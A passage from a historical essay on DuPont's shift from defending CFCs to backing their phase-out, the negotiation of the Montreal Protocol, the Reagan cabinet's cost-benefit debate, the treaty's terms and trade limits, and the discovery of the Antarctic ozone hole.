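But before a chemical that worked in the laboratory could become a product, somebody had to find out whether it was toxic, learn to make it cheaply in large amounts, and redesign the equipment that would use it. In 1980 DuPont published its conclusion that several compounds were safe enough and would suit some existing uses of CFCs. HCFC-22 was already in mass production, but manufacturers would have needed different equipment to use it widely in place of CFC-12.

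Price was the bigger obstacle. Dugoua reports that manufacturers stopped researching substitutes around 1981, when they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A refrigerator company that paid extra for a substitute coolant would not get a better refrigerator, and its competitors could keep buying CFCs.

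Accounts of how much DuPont had spent by then vary widely. Smith gives $3 million to $4 million a year in the 1970s, while Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives about $70 million for the second half of the decade. The $70 million looks doubtful, because a DuPont spokeswoman claimed only $15 million in 1987, when she had good reason to name a large figure.

DuPont said that the market had dictated the decision, which was true but incomplete. In 1980 the company had also helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an association of CFC producers and users, to resist EPA's proposal for further controls. DuPont was therefore partly responsible for the lack of regulation that made substitutes unsaleable.

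### September 1986: accepting a limit

By the mid-1980s, demand for CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam had more than made up for the demand lost from spray cans. DuPont knew this from an industry reporting system it had helped set up. Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, who had carried out the company's June 1986 review of the ozone forecasts, recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

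Steed also had political reasons for wanting a change of policy. He and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, thought that strict American regulation would come unless the industry acted first. DuPont had learned from the 1978 spray-can ban that American rules put it at a disadvantage when its foreign competitors did not face them. An international limit would at least apply to those competitors too.

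DuPont had been working to persuade the Alliance's other members to support international limits, and it held back its own endorsement until the Alliance had announced its support. The order mattered because many members bought CFCs rather than making them, and they would have to pay for any change.

Glas wrote in his statement that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that scientists could not say what rate of growth would be safe and might need decades to find out. In the meantime, he wrote, it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs." He asked for a protocol under the Vienna Convention and wanted EPA to work out American policy with a committee of producers, users, environmental groups and federal agencies.

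Glas did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole, and he cited measurements that showed no persistent change in total global ozone over twenty years. But a company spokesman attributed the new policy partly to the discovery of the Antarctic loss, according to an environmental newsletter by Peter Montague.

Even a freeze would change what customers did, because a company that expects to sell more air conditioners every year cannot rely on a coolant whose supply will never grow. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont understood this and saw the limit as the start of a move to other chemicals. They call DuPont's decision the critical moment in the controversy, but concede that an outsider might have taken it for a way to prop up the price of a poor product.

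Once the industry had admitted that it could develop substitutes in five years, EPA and environmental groups called for an end to ozone-depleting chemicals within ten years, but DuPont wanted 20 to 30. It supported the Montreal terms because American law might otherwise be stricter, and its support depended on assurances from US officials that the treaty would not favour European producers. When EPA proposed domestic rules to carry out the treaty, Fay told a reporter he was glad that they "stuck closely to the international accord" (Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*).

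When the treaty was signed, DuPont spokeswoman Cathy Forte still said that its cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* also reports her saying that alternatives were five to seven years away. Smith writes that DuPont lobbied for a stronger agreement in this period. But the testimony she quotes comes from a 1990 hearing and describes the company's position about a year earlier, so it does not show what DuPont wanted in 1987.

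### Whether DuPont had a substitute ready

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty to profit from it. A milder version of this story, still told today, is that the treaty was easy because substitutes were already available.

Dugoua tested both ideas by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes. She compared these counts with those for a group of hazardous air pollutants that had similar industrial uses but were unrelated to ozone. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them once the treaty created a market. Patenting was the main way to protect a new chemical, and a company that waited risked losing the claim to a rival. But few patents or articles appeared before 1987, and afterwards the numbers climbed gradually instead of jumping. The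 difference between the two groups became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles.

Her main method gives an increase of about 400 per cent in patents and 500 per cent in articles. An alternative, which builds a closer comparison from a weighted mix of the other chemicals, gives about 135 and 180 per cent. The effect is therefore clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of the alarming scientific findings that followed six months later. She checked whether pressure from shoppers might explain the rise, and found a similar increase for substitutes not used in consumer products.

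The results are evidence against a secret breakthrough and against describing the substitutes as "readily available". In the version published in 2025, Dugoua argues that the treaty caused much of the innovation that later made deeper cuts affordable.

### What a dearer refrigerant costs

Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. A refrigerator contains very little of either chemical, so the higher price would add little to the cost of making one.

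A hypothetical $600 refrigerator contains half a pound of CFC-12 as coolant and two pounds of CFC-11 in its insulating foam, both priced at $1 a pound. The $1 price is realistic, since the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Freon had sold for less than that six years earlier. The other figures are only plausible round numbers.

CFCs: 2.5 lb × $1 = $2.50

Substitutes at ten times the price: 2.5 lb × $10 = $25

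Increase: $22.50, or 3.75 per cent of $600

At five times the price, the increase is $10, or under 2 per cent. If only the coolant changes, the increase is $4.50 even at ten times the price.

Redesigning refrigerators added more to their cost than the substitute chemicals did. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the extra cost of a new domestic refrigerator at $60. It priced substitutes at three times as much as CFCs for coolant and twice as much for insulation. With the quantities assumed here, the chemicals would account for only $3 of the $60. Appliance companies therefore cared more about the timetable than about the price of the coolant. They wanted to change their designs as substitutes arrived, without making existing equipment obsolete.

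People who already owned equipment that used CFCs were less protected from rising costs. By 1994, one car air-conditioning shop was charging more than $100 to refill an older unit, a job that had recently cost $40 (Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*).

For the producers, the high price was the attraction. Suppose that a company sells only 40 per cent of its old volume, at five times the old price. Its revenue doubles:

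0.4 × 5 = 2

The 40 per cent figure reflects DuPont's later plan to meet up to that share of future CFC demand with HCFCs. Revenue alone does not show how profitable the substitutes would be, because they cost more to make and each one required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment to develop. But few companies had the money or the engineers to develop them, and the big ones planned to specialise in different compounds, so DuPont could expect less competition and better margins than it had ever had with Freon.

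Substitutes could not compete while anyone could buy unlimited CFCs for $1 a pound. A legal limit makes CFCs scarce, so their price rises until substitutes can compete. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that merely holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent.

### March 1988: giving up CFCs

Early in 1988 three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Heckert, by then chairman, replied on 4 March that the company stood by the promise, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in a Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*). On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out completely.

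Meanwhile, an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, had found unexpectedly large ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. McFarland was the only panel member from industry, so DuPont understood the findings well. When the panel published them, he and Steed told the head of the Freon division that CFC production would have to nearly end for the ozone layer to recover. Senior management agreed within a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that, by the company's own analysis, the Montreal terms would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century.

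DuPont also expected the findings to bring stricter regulation, and bills already before Congress went further than the treaty. Malloy, a DuPont vice-president, warned that other producers would announce their withdrawal from CFCs if DuPont did not. He wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the credit. An announcement would also prompt customers to prepare quickly for the substitutes that DuPont hoped to sell them.

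The company set no date for ending production. It hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, and it warned that people might otherwise face "changes in everyday living", such as buildings redesigned to let in a breeze. Some of its oldest allies were unhappy, because companies in the Alliance owned or serviced billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs and now wondered who would supply the chemicals. Rival producers were unimpressed. Mike Harris of ICI said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

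DuPont did not stop making CFCs until the mid-1990s. Smith treats the delay as a broken promise and evidence that DuPont put its shareholders first. Falkner, however, writes that DuPont had planned to stop in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year after American car companies complained that 140 million cars still needed CFCs for their air conditioners.

### Science, profit or the threat of regulation

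DuPont always said it had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, one of its managers, told Congress that in the week of the 1988 decision nobody had discussed how it would affect the company's finances. He may well have been right. If Maxwell and Briscoe's account is correct, the managers had settled the commercial question in 1986 and did not need to discuss it again.

The timing is the best evidence for DuPont's version. Twenty days passed between Heckert's refusal and the announcement, too few for the profits on CFCs or the likely cost of substitutes to have changed much. The scientific findings had changed, so the scientists' advice probably triggered the decision. But the same findings also made stricter laws more likely, so the timing alone cannot show whether the advice or the prospect of those laws persuaded the board.

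The panel's report did not prescribe a policy. According to Falkner, most of the industries that used CFCs continued to defend the Montreal terms as a reasonable compromise, even though they had read the same report as DuPont. Something besides the science must explain why DuPont reacted differently, and its strength in chemical research is an obvious candidate.

DuPont's research budget also fits a commercial explanation. Smith finds that from 1986 to 1988 the Freon division spent less than half the company's average share of sales on developing substitutes. Falkner reports that DuPont committed over $30 million to the work in 1988, after the signing, and over $45 million in 1989. The company seems to have waited for the law to create a market before it invested. This spending does not seem to fit the cynical explanation Europeans suspected, that DuPont already had a substitute and needed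 a treaty to sell it.

Some observers have suggested that DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were running out. DuPont officials denied this, and Smith's chronology supports them, since it puts the patents' expiry in the 1940s.

Fear of American regulation explains the producers' position in 1986 better than hope of profit does. A company that mainly wanted to sell substitutes would likely have pressed for early, deep cuts. DuPont instead asked for a limit on emissions, wanted decades to make the transition, and still called cuts unnecessary when governments signed the treaty. The prospect of profit from substitutes made regulation tolerable, and by 1988 it had made a phase-out attractive. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves argue that economic incentives were not enough, and that the treaty also needed the support of political values and scientific knowledge.

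### Customers and lawmakers who did not follow the plan

Falkner concludes that the CFC industry "never found a win-win solution possible". Producers had resisted regulation for more than a decade, and accepting it was their second-best option. Their customers also had different interests from theirs, which gave governments and campaigners room to ask for more than the chemical companies wanted.

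Electronics companies caused DuPont the most trouble. They used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and had long called it essential, and the US military required CFC solvents for the equipment it bought. Chemical companies thought CFC-113 would be the hardest CFC to replace. But in 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product, which Smith says came from citrus fruit, could clean the boards instead. Other manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or changed their production so that the boards needed no cleaning. An environmental manager at one large company told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that it was better to move at their own pace.

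World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business before it had a replacement to sell. AT&T, IBM, Northern Telecom and other electronics companies shared their methods for cleaning without CFC-113 through an association that published free guidebooks with the EPA. They could give the methods away because cleaning was a tiny part of the cost of their products and they did not make their money from solvents.

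The same thing happened with spray cans in Europe. CFC producers there offered HCFC-22 as the new propellant, but companies such as Johnson Wax chose hydrocarbons and advertised their products as "ozone friendly". Companies had to convert their factories to use hydrocarbons, but after that hydrocarbons were cheaper than HCFCs, and the rest of the European industry soon switched too.

The producers did better with refrigeration, where they had close ties to the equipment manufacturers. But Greenpeace bypassed them in 1992 by persuading a nearly bankrupt East German company, DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. The larger German manufacturers first campaigned against the design and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 per cent of the German household refrigerator market. Hoechst, the biggest German CFC producer, had been counting on that market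 for its HFCs. In the United States, however, safety regulations effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out, and large commercial systems nearly everywhere stayed with HCFCs and HFCs.

Congress took some of the remaining profit. When the law limits supply, a producer can earn a windfall by selling a chemical for far more than it costs to make. Smith says DuPont at first chose not to do this because it wanted to keep its customers for the substitutes. Environmental groups still pressed for a windfall tax on CFCs, and Congress passed one. By 1994 the tax was $4.35 a pound, more than four times what the chemical itself had cost in the late 1980s, and Freon sold for $20 a pound or more.

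Congress also restricted the substitutes. DuPont's 1986 statement had recommended a chemical it called CFC-22, which the industry later renamed HCFC-22. The magazine Multinational Monitor (1990) accused DuPont of using a play on words to preserve a multibillion-dollar market, since the new name made an ozone-destroying chemical sound like something else. The accusation was unfair about the chemistry, because the hydrogen atom makes a real difference, but the substitutes did still destroy ozone. A UNEP review of alternatives warned that HCFC-22 might become central to refrigeration or might be controlled itself.

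DuPont told Congress in 1990 that HCFCs were the only near-term replacement for CFCs in many uses. It argued that even the possibility of regulating HCFCs would discourage companies from investing in them, and that customers would then keep using CFCs longer. The argument had some force, since a plant takes years to pay for itself. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used of them. By 1991 DuPont had accepted controls on the most damaging HCFCs but was still defending others, such as HCFC-123, which had less than 2 per cent of CFC-12's power to destroy ozone.

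## How governments bargained from Vienna to Montreal

By September 1986 the American CFC industry had accepted the idea of an international limit, but governments still had to write one. Their first attempt had failed in March 1985, when they met in Vienna to adopt the framework convention. Two groups of countries proposed controls there, and each proposal would have required more of other countries than of its sponsors.

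The United States, Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, known as the Toronto Group after the city where they first met, wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in most spray cans. The United States and Sweden already had such bans at home. The European Community wanted other producers to accept the cap on production capacity that already applied to its own members.

Each side could point to a fault in the other's plan. If a country used 100 units of CFCs a year, half of them in spray cans, a spray-can ban would cut its use to 50 at once. But if the other uses grew by 5 per cent a year, the total would return to 100 in about 14 years. A capacity cap would cover every use, but European companies had unused capacity, and a factory running at 70 per cent of capacity when the cap started could still raise its output by 43 per cent.

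The Europeans also thought the American proposal unfair. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, reminded the secretary of state why other governments had rejected it. Even with its spray-can ban, the United States used more CFCs per person than the Community did, and American factories had made most of the long-lived CFCs that would go on damaging the ozone layer. (John Negroponte was the assistant secretary responsible for environmental affairs.)

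The conference therefore adopted a convention without controls. At the last moment the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution. According to a student essay from Central College (2019), it authorised UNEP to reopen negotiations with a target date of 1987. The delegates agreed to that date and to holding expert workshops before the new talks.

### From 95 per cent to 50

Talks resumed in Geneva in December 1986. The State Department had approved the American delegation's formal negotiating authority on 28 November, under its Circular 175 procedure. According to extracts attached to a later briefing, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), the delegation was to seek an early freeze on the most damaging chemicals, followed by scheduled cuts until only uses without a commercial substitute remained. Regular reviews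 of the science could change the list of chemicals or the schedule. *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015) gives the largest cut under discussion as 95 per cent of 1986 levels.

The Americans had dropped the demand for a worldwide spray-can ban. They now wanted to limit each country's total CFCs and let its government decide how to meet the limit. This proposal combined the broad coverage of the European cap with the Toronto Group's insistence on real cuts. It also gave the Europeans an advantage, because they could start by giving up CFC spray cans, a relatively easy cut that the Americans had already made.

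The State Department had a diplomatic reason for preferring the near-elimination of CFCs to a permanent quota. A quota would raise the question of what share developing countries deserved. The department thought those countries would have less reason to claim a share if the market was about to disappear.

The Community, Japan and the Soviet Union wanted to control only CFC-11 and CFC-12. Benedick told the Senate in 2005 that company executives often served on European delegations, and that his team once found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. He was describing his opponents, but the letterhead detail is specific and consistent with other accounts of the Community's position.

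The second session took place in Vienna in February 1987. By late spring the Community had proposed a freeze followed by an automatic 20 per cent cut, as Secretary of State George Shultz noted in a letter attached to the same briefing. Shultz, American ambassadors and the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, had been lobbying foreign governments. West Germany and Japan told the Americans that the lobbying had influenced them to rethink their positions.

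Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian who headed UNEP, played a larger part in the talks from the third session, in Geneva at the end of April. Negroponte (1987), in *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, credited Tolba's "effective leadership" with bringing agreement within reach, and reminded Deputy Secretary John Whitehead that he had urged Tolba in February to become more active. Tolba had the heads of a few delegations work on the controls without their full teams. The group included the United States, Canada, Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union. The European Commission, Britain, Belgium and Denmark spoke for the Community. Those three countries were the previous, current and next holders of its rotating presidency, so Britain, which opposed strong controls, had to represent the Community alongside Denmark, which favoured them.

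The result was a non-binding draft called the Chairman's text. It provided for a freeze at 1986 levels within two years of the treaty's entry into force, and a 20 per cent cut two years after that. A further 30 per cent cut would follow either after six years, if a majority of the parties confirmed it, or after eight years, unless two-thirds voted to cancel it.

According to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the United States had proposed a 95 per cent cut in December and retreated to 50 per cent in April under pressure from some of its own senior officials. Shultz, however, told a cabinet colleague that agreement was within reach "largely on U.S. terms". He wanted to protect the draft, so he had reason to call it an American success, but his description is defensible. Although the proposed cut was smaller, the draft kept the American design of a freeze, dated cuts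 and scientific reviews, and the Community had moved from a capacity cap to considering a 50 per cent cut.

### The challenge in Washington

The most serious threat to the draft came from within the American government. A treaty would require domestic regulations, so the White House's Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese, claimed a say in it. Several members, including Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials of the White House science and budget offices, thought the State Department and EPA had gone too far.

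The doubts predated the Chairman's text. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified government records, summarises a February memo by Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow on leave from the *Wall Street Journal*. Gigot asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified reducing CFCs, and he preferred a freeze. He warned that the Reagan administration might end up allied with Germany's Green Party.

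The Interior Department revived the argument from Vienna that the Europeans and Japanese, who had not banned CFC spray cans in 1978, should have to do so before anyone scheduled further cuts. Interior and the science office also wanted mandatory verification, votes weighted towards the big producers, and membership by most or all potential producers. Benedick agreed that these were desirable but objected to making them absolute conditions for American membership. He suspected that some agencies were using them to prevent a treaty.

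The council met on 20 May without reaching a decision. On 1 June Shultz wrote to Meese, arguing that reopening the American position would damage the country's credibility and could lead to the outcome American companies feared most, strict controls that applied only to them. Meese replied the next day that every interested cabinet member should be heard.

Shultz had good reason to warn of controls at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA, and the resulting court order required the agency to publish a proposed decision on further CFC regulation by 1 December 1987. State Department lawyers advised that the courts would probably overturn a decision to do nothing, because the government had already said so much about the risk. Bills before Congress would have cut American CFCs by up to 95 per cent whatever other countries did. Officials who disliked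 regulation therefore had to compare the treaty with a likely domestic rule, since leaving CFCs alone was hardly an option.

At the end of May newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested people could protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun lotion. *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration* calls this an anecdotal report, and Hodel's exact words are uncertain, but the story spread quickly, and the cartoonist Herblock drew it in June. The idea had an obvious flaw, since these measures would not protect cattle or plankton. On 5 June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution asking the administration to negotiate a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 per cent, and eventually the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

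Benedick told the Senate that the opponents had also tried to remove him as chief negotiator. He thought the ridicule and the backlash from Congress, scientists and the press eventually led to Reagan's personal decision. He was not a neutral witness, and the Senate resolution would have made the administration's position awkward even without the ridicule. But the leak turned a dispute over voting rules and percentages into something newspaper readers could follow.

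### What the economists counted

The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists, had meanwhile compared the treaty's costs and benefits. On 15 May one of its members, Thomas Moore, asked the Domestic Policy Council's staff to include the results in their background paper. The economists had used EPA's forecasts of ozone loss to estimate how many more Americans would die of skin cancer, put a money value on preventing each death, and compared the total with the cost of reducing CFC use.

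The value was based on what economists call the value of a statistical life. If each of 1,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, the group would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life.

Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, reported that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700. He valued preventing the first set of deaths at $1,328 billion and the second at $106 billion, in 1987 dollars. Industry expected a freeze to cost the country about $1 billion by 2000. Moore instead used the higher of EPA's estimates and put the discounted cost of the freeze and the 20 per cent cut at no more than $13 billion.

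$1,328 billion ÷ $13 billion ≈ 102

He rounded this to 100 to 1. He also called the benefits a lower bound, because they left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage to crops and wildlife.

Moore assumed that people would not change their behaviour, though wearing hats and sunglasses might have prevented some of the extra deaths. By his figures, it would have had to prevent about 99 per cent of them before the first stage of controls stopped being worth its cost.

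The treatment of future deaths is harder to judge. Dividing Moore's benefits by his deaths gives about $1.3 million for each death prevented, after discounting, which is the practice of counting a future benefit for less than a present one. Many of these deaths lay far in the future. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, preventing a death 75 years from now counts for only about a nineteenth as much as preventing one today:

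1 ÷ 1.04⁷⁵ ≈ 1/19

If 75 years were the typical delay, a present value of $1.3 million would imply a statistical life worth about $25 million, far more than American agencies used. The economists must have discounted future lives very little, or assumed that their value would rise over time. DeCanio (2003), who wrote the underlying staff memo with Susan Woodward, supports this reading in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*. He explains that under a principle of neutrality between generations, any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

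A less generous calculation shows how much depended on that choice. Suppose a statistical life is always worth $2 million, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and the typical delay is 75 years:

freeze and 20 per cent cut: 992,900 × $2 million ÷ 19 ≈ $105 billion

further 30 per cent cut: 78,700 × $2 million ÷ 19 ≈ $8 billion

The first stage still brings benefits eight times its maximum cost, but the second might not pay for itself, depending on the price of substitutes. Moore wrote that the extra 30 per cent cut appeared justified but had a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs, and he noted that governments would review the evidence before making it.

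The analysis compared American deaths with American costs on the assumption that other countries would also make cuts, so it supported a treaty much more strongly than unilateral American action. The economists made this argument themselves in *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the Council of Economic Advisers' talking points for a meeting with Reagan on 18 June. They argued that controls forced on the United States by Congress or the courts would give other producers "a free ride". They also reminded the president that they had begun as sceptics and that environmentalists had too often been like "the boy who cried 'wolf'".

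### Reagan's decision

On the day of the meeting, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." The Domestic Policy Council gave him a paper listing ten questions and the agencies that supported each answer. By 24 June he had initialled the answer favoured by the State Department and EPA for every question.

Most agencies already agreed on the freeze, and most accepted an automatic 20 per cent cut. They mainly disagreed about the next 30 per cent. Commerce, Interior and the science office did not want to schedule it. Six other agencies would schedule it only if the parties later voted in favour. Only the State Department and EPA wanted it to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to cancel it, and Reagan chose their version.

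The voting rule mattered because some governments would probably change their minds. Suppose 30 countries have joined. If the cut needs a majority in favour, 15 countries can stop it by voting no. If it goes ahead automatically, opponents need 20 votes to stop it. A chemical company deciding whether to build a plant for substitutes could rely far more on the second rule, which is why Thomas defended firm schedules.

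Reagan's choice has several explanations. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions. The National Security Archive gives the cost-benefit analysis a major role, but calls the days between 18 and 24 June something of a mystery. It also notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and his more conservative advisers. Shultz told documentary makers that Reagan's skin-cancer surgery and love of the outdoors may have helped him see the danger, and Thomas told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business was too.

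The cost-benefit figures cannot be the whole explanation, because they were overwhelming for the first stage, on which most of the cabinet agreed anyway, and weakest for the 30 per cent cut that divided it. Moore's remark that a review would come first was compatible with either voting rule. Shultz's argument about credibility applied directly to the disputed point, because the second cut was already in the Chairman's text. The 50 per cent figure in the Senate resolution also applied directly to that point. The economists probably made it hard to call the treaty extravagant, while Congress, the courts and the State Department made it risky to weaken.

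### The terms signed in September

Negotiators met again in Montreal on 8 September, and governments signed on the 16th. The treaty covered five CFCs (CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons, which are bromine compounds used mainly to put out fires. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, sets out the timetable for industrial countries:

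- July 1989: CFC consumption no higher than in 1986.
- January 1992: halon consumption no higher than in 1986, with no further cuts scheduled.
- July 1993: CFC consumption no more than 80 per cent of the 1986 level.
- July 1998: CFC consumption no more than 50 per cent of the 1986 level.

The last cut would take effect automatically unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, also representing two-thirds of their total consumption, voted to cancel it. The two cuts had calendar dates, whereas the Chairman's text had counted the years from entry into force, so a government could no longer postpone them by ratifying late.

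The negotiators defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 10 and exports 30 consumes 80. The American side had favoured limiting consumption over limiting production alone, which would have left importing countries dependent on what existing producers chose to sell them. The final treaty limited both, but production could exceed the consumption limit by 10 per cent of the 1986 level, and later by 15 per cent, to supply developing countries and let companies close inefficient plants.

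Governments agreed to limit the total of their CFCs, with each chemical's weight multiplied by its power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, so a country could cut some CFCs more than others. CFC-12 had a factor of 1 and CFC-113 a factor of 0.8, so a country could lower its total by 100 units by cutting either 100 tonnes of CFC-12 or 125 tonnes of CFC-113. The US Defense and Commerce departments had asked to leave CFC-113 out of the 20 per cent cut because of its military uses. The final rule partly met this request by letting the government protect CFC-113 if it cut other CFCs more deeply.

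Other clauses dealt with particular governments' objections. Sofaer and Negroponte explained in *Transmittal to the Senate of the Montreal Protocol* (1987) that the Soviet Union could add the output of factories already in its five-year plan to its 1986 baseline, provided its consumption stayed below half a kilogram per person. The Community's twelve members could meet the consumption limits jointly if all of them joined the protocol, but each had to meet the production limits separately.

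Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each control by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. The clause was meant to attract countries that had contributed little to the damage, but it could have allowed a great deal of new production. About 3.8 billion people lived in developing countries, so the theoretical maximum was:

3.8 billion × 0.3 kg ≈ 1.1 million tonnes a year

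The companies that reported their output made about 806,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987. Few poor countries could have increased their consumption fast enough to reach the limit, but large ones such as China and India could have cancelled out much of the saving elsewhere without reaching it. The treaty called for richer countries to help with substitutes and equipment but did not specify how much they should pay.

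From 1990 the parties had to review the controls at least every four years against new scientific, technical and economic evidence. They could then tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, and the decision would bind all parties. Governments that thought a 50 per cent cut was too small could therefore sign and keep pressing for deeper cuts.

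### The dispute over entry into force

In the last week the Americans nearly upset the agreement themselves. Under the draft, countries with 40 per cent of world CFC production could keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it. The American delegation now wanted to lower that share to 10 per cent, so practically every significant producer would have to ratify first. In its editorial *Spraying Doom on a Good Effort*, the Los Angeles Times accused the administration of turning good environmental policy into bad trade policy.

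The demand made commercial sense because a foreign rival that did not cut production could take customers from American companies that did. In June, the Interior Department and the science office had pressed for near-universal membership, and Reagan's chief of staff, Howard Baker, had wanted participation well above the 50 per cent that State Department negotiators had in mind. But a 90 per cent threshold would have let Japan or the Soviet Union, for example, hold up everyone else.

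The negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect once at least 11 countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had joined. The United States and the Community each accounted for about 30 per cent, so if either stayed out, nearly every other country would have to join. Smaller consumers had no comparable power to hold up the treaty. After the signing, the State Department cabled its embassies to urge governments to join by the end of 1988, and enough did for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989.

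### How trade limits made staying out expensive

A high threshold could keep companies in the first few countries from facing unregulated rivals alone, but it could not persuade the remaining countries to join. Without some penalty, a country that stayed out would get the same ozone layer as everyone else without paying for substitutes. It might also attract factories from countries that had joined.

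The treaty therefore restricted trade with non-members. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They would then list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing those too. Within five years they would decide whether they could restrict goods, such as electronics, that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. From 1993, any CFCs that an industrial country sold to a non-member would count as the seller's own consumption. A non-member could escape the import bans if it followed the treaty's rules and supplied data to prove it.

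In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these limits changed the incentives for countries deciding whether to join. A simple example shows how. Suppose that substitutes would cost a country $10 million a year, and that it earns $40 million a year by exporting refrigerators and similar goods. If countries representing a share *s* of its export market have joined and shut out its products, staying out costs it:

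s × $40 million

When treaty members make up 10 per cent of a country's market, the country loses $4 million by staying out but saves $10 million, so it stays out. Above 25 per cent, it does better to join. At two-thirds, it would lose nearly $27 million by staying out. With each new member, the remaining countries lose more by staying out, so a treaty that starts with enough large markets can keep growing. In Barrett's account, the entry threshold and the trade limits reinforced each other, since countries bound themselves only when enough others had done so to make membership worthwhile.

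Governments often threaten trade sanctions they would rather not carry out, because sanctions hurt their own importers and consumers. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was more credible because parties that closed their markets to non-members also protected their own manufacturers and kept production from moving abroad. The Domestic Policy Council's paper supports this part of his argument. It listed protecting American industry as one purpose of a trade clause, along with stopping other countries from profiting by staying out. The Commerce Department still opposed trade restrictions unless nothing else would protect American companies.

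The trade limits put less pressure on a country that produced CFCs mainly for its own people. If it exported $5 million worth of refrigerators and would have to spend $10 million on substitutes, even a complete ban on those exports would cost it less than switching. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." McDonald reported that, two years after the signing, many developing countries were still waiting for concrete offers of help before they would join.

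## The Antarctic ozone hole and its disputed part in the treaty

In 1977 the British Antarctic Survey hired Jonathan Shanklin, a 24-year-old physicist, and gave him a backlog of ozone readings that existed only on paper. The readings came from Halley, an Antarctic research station with a continuous series going back to 1956. Observers there used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that measures the ultraviolet light reaching it to calculate how much ozone is overhead.

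The discovery began with preparations for an open day. According to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, the public body that funds British research, people were worried about Concorde's exhaust and spray cans. Shanklin doubted that either was a threat. He decided to show visitors that ozone over Halley had not changed in a decade, but the newer spring readings were lower.

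At first he thought this was an Antarctic oddity. As he worked through the backlog, he found that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Benedick puts the loss at about 40 per cent compared with the 1960s, and adds that the ozone recovered towards the end of each spring.

The two figures are not far apart. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Starting from a round 300 units, or three millimetres:

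a loss of one-third: 300 × 2/3 = 200 units

a loss of 40 per cent: 300 × 0.6 = 180 units

The October readings at Halley first fell below 200 units in 1983, according to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*

### Why nobody expected it

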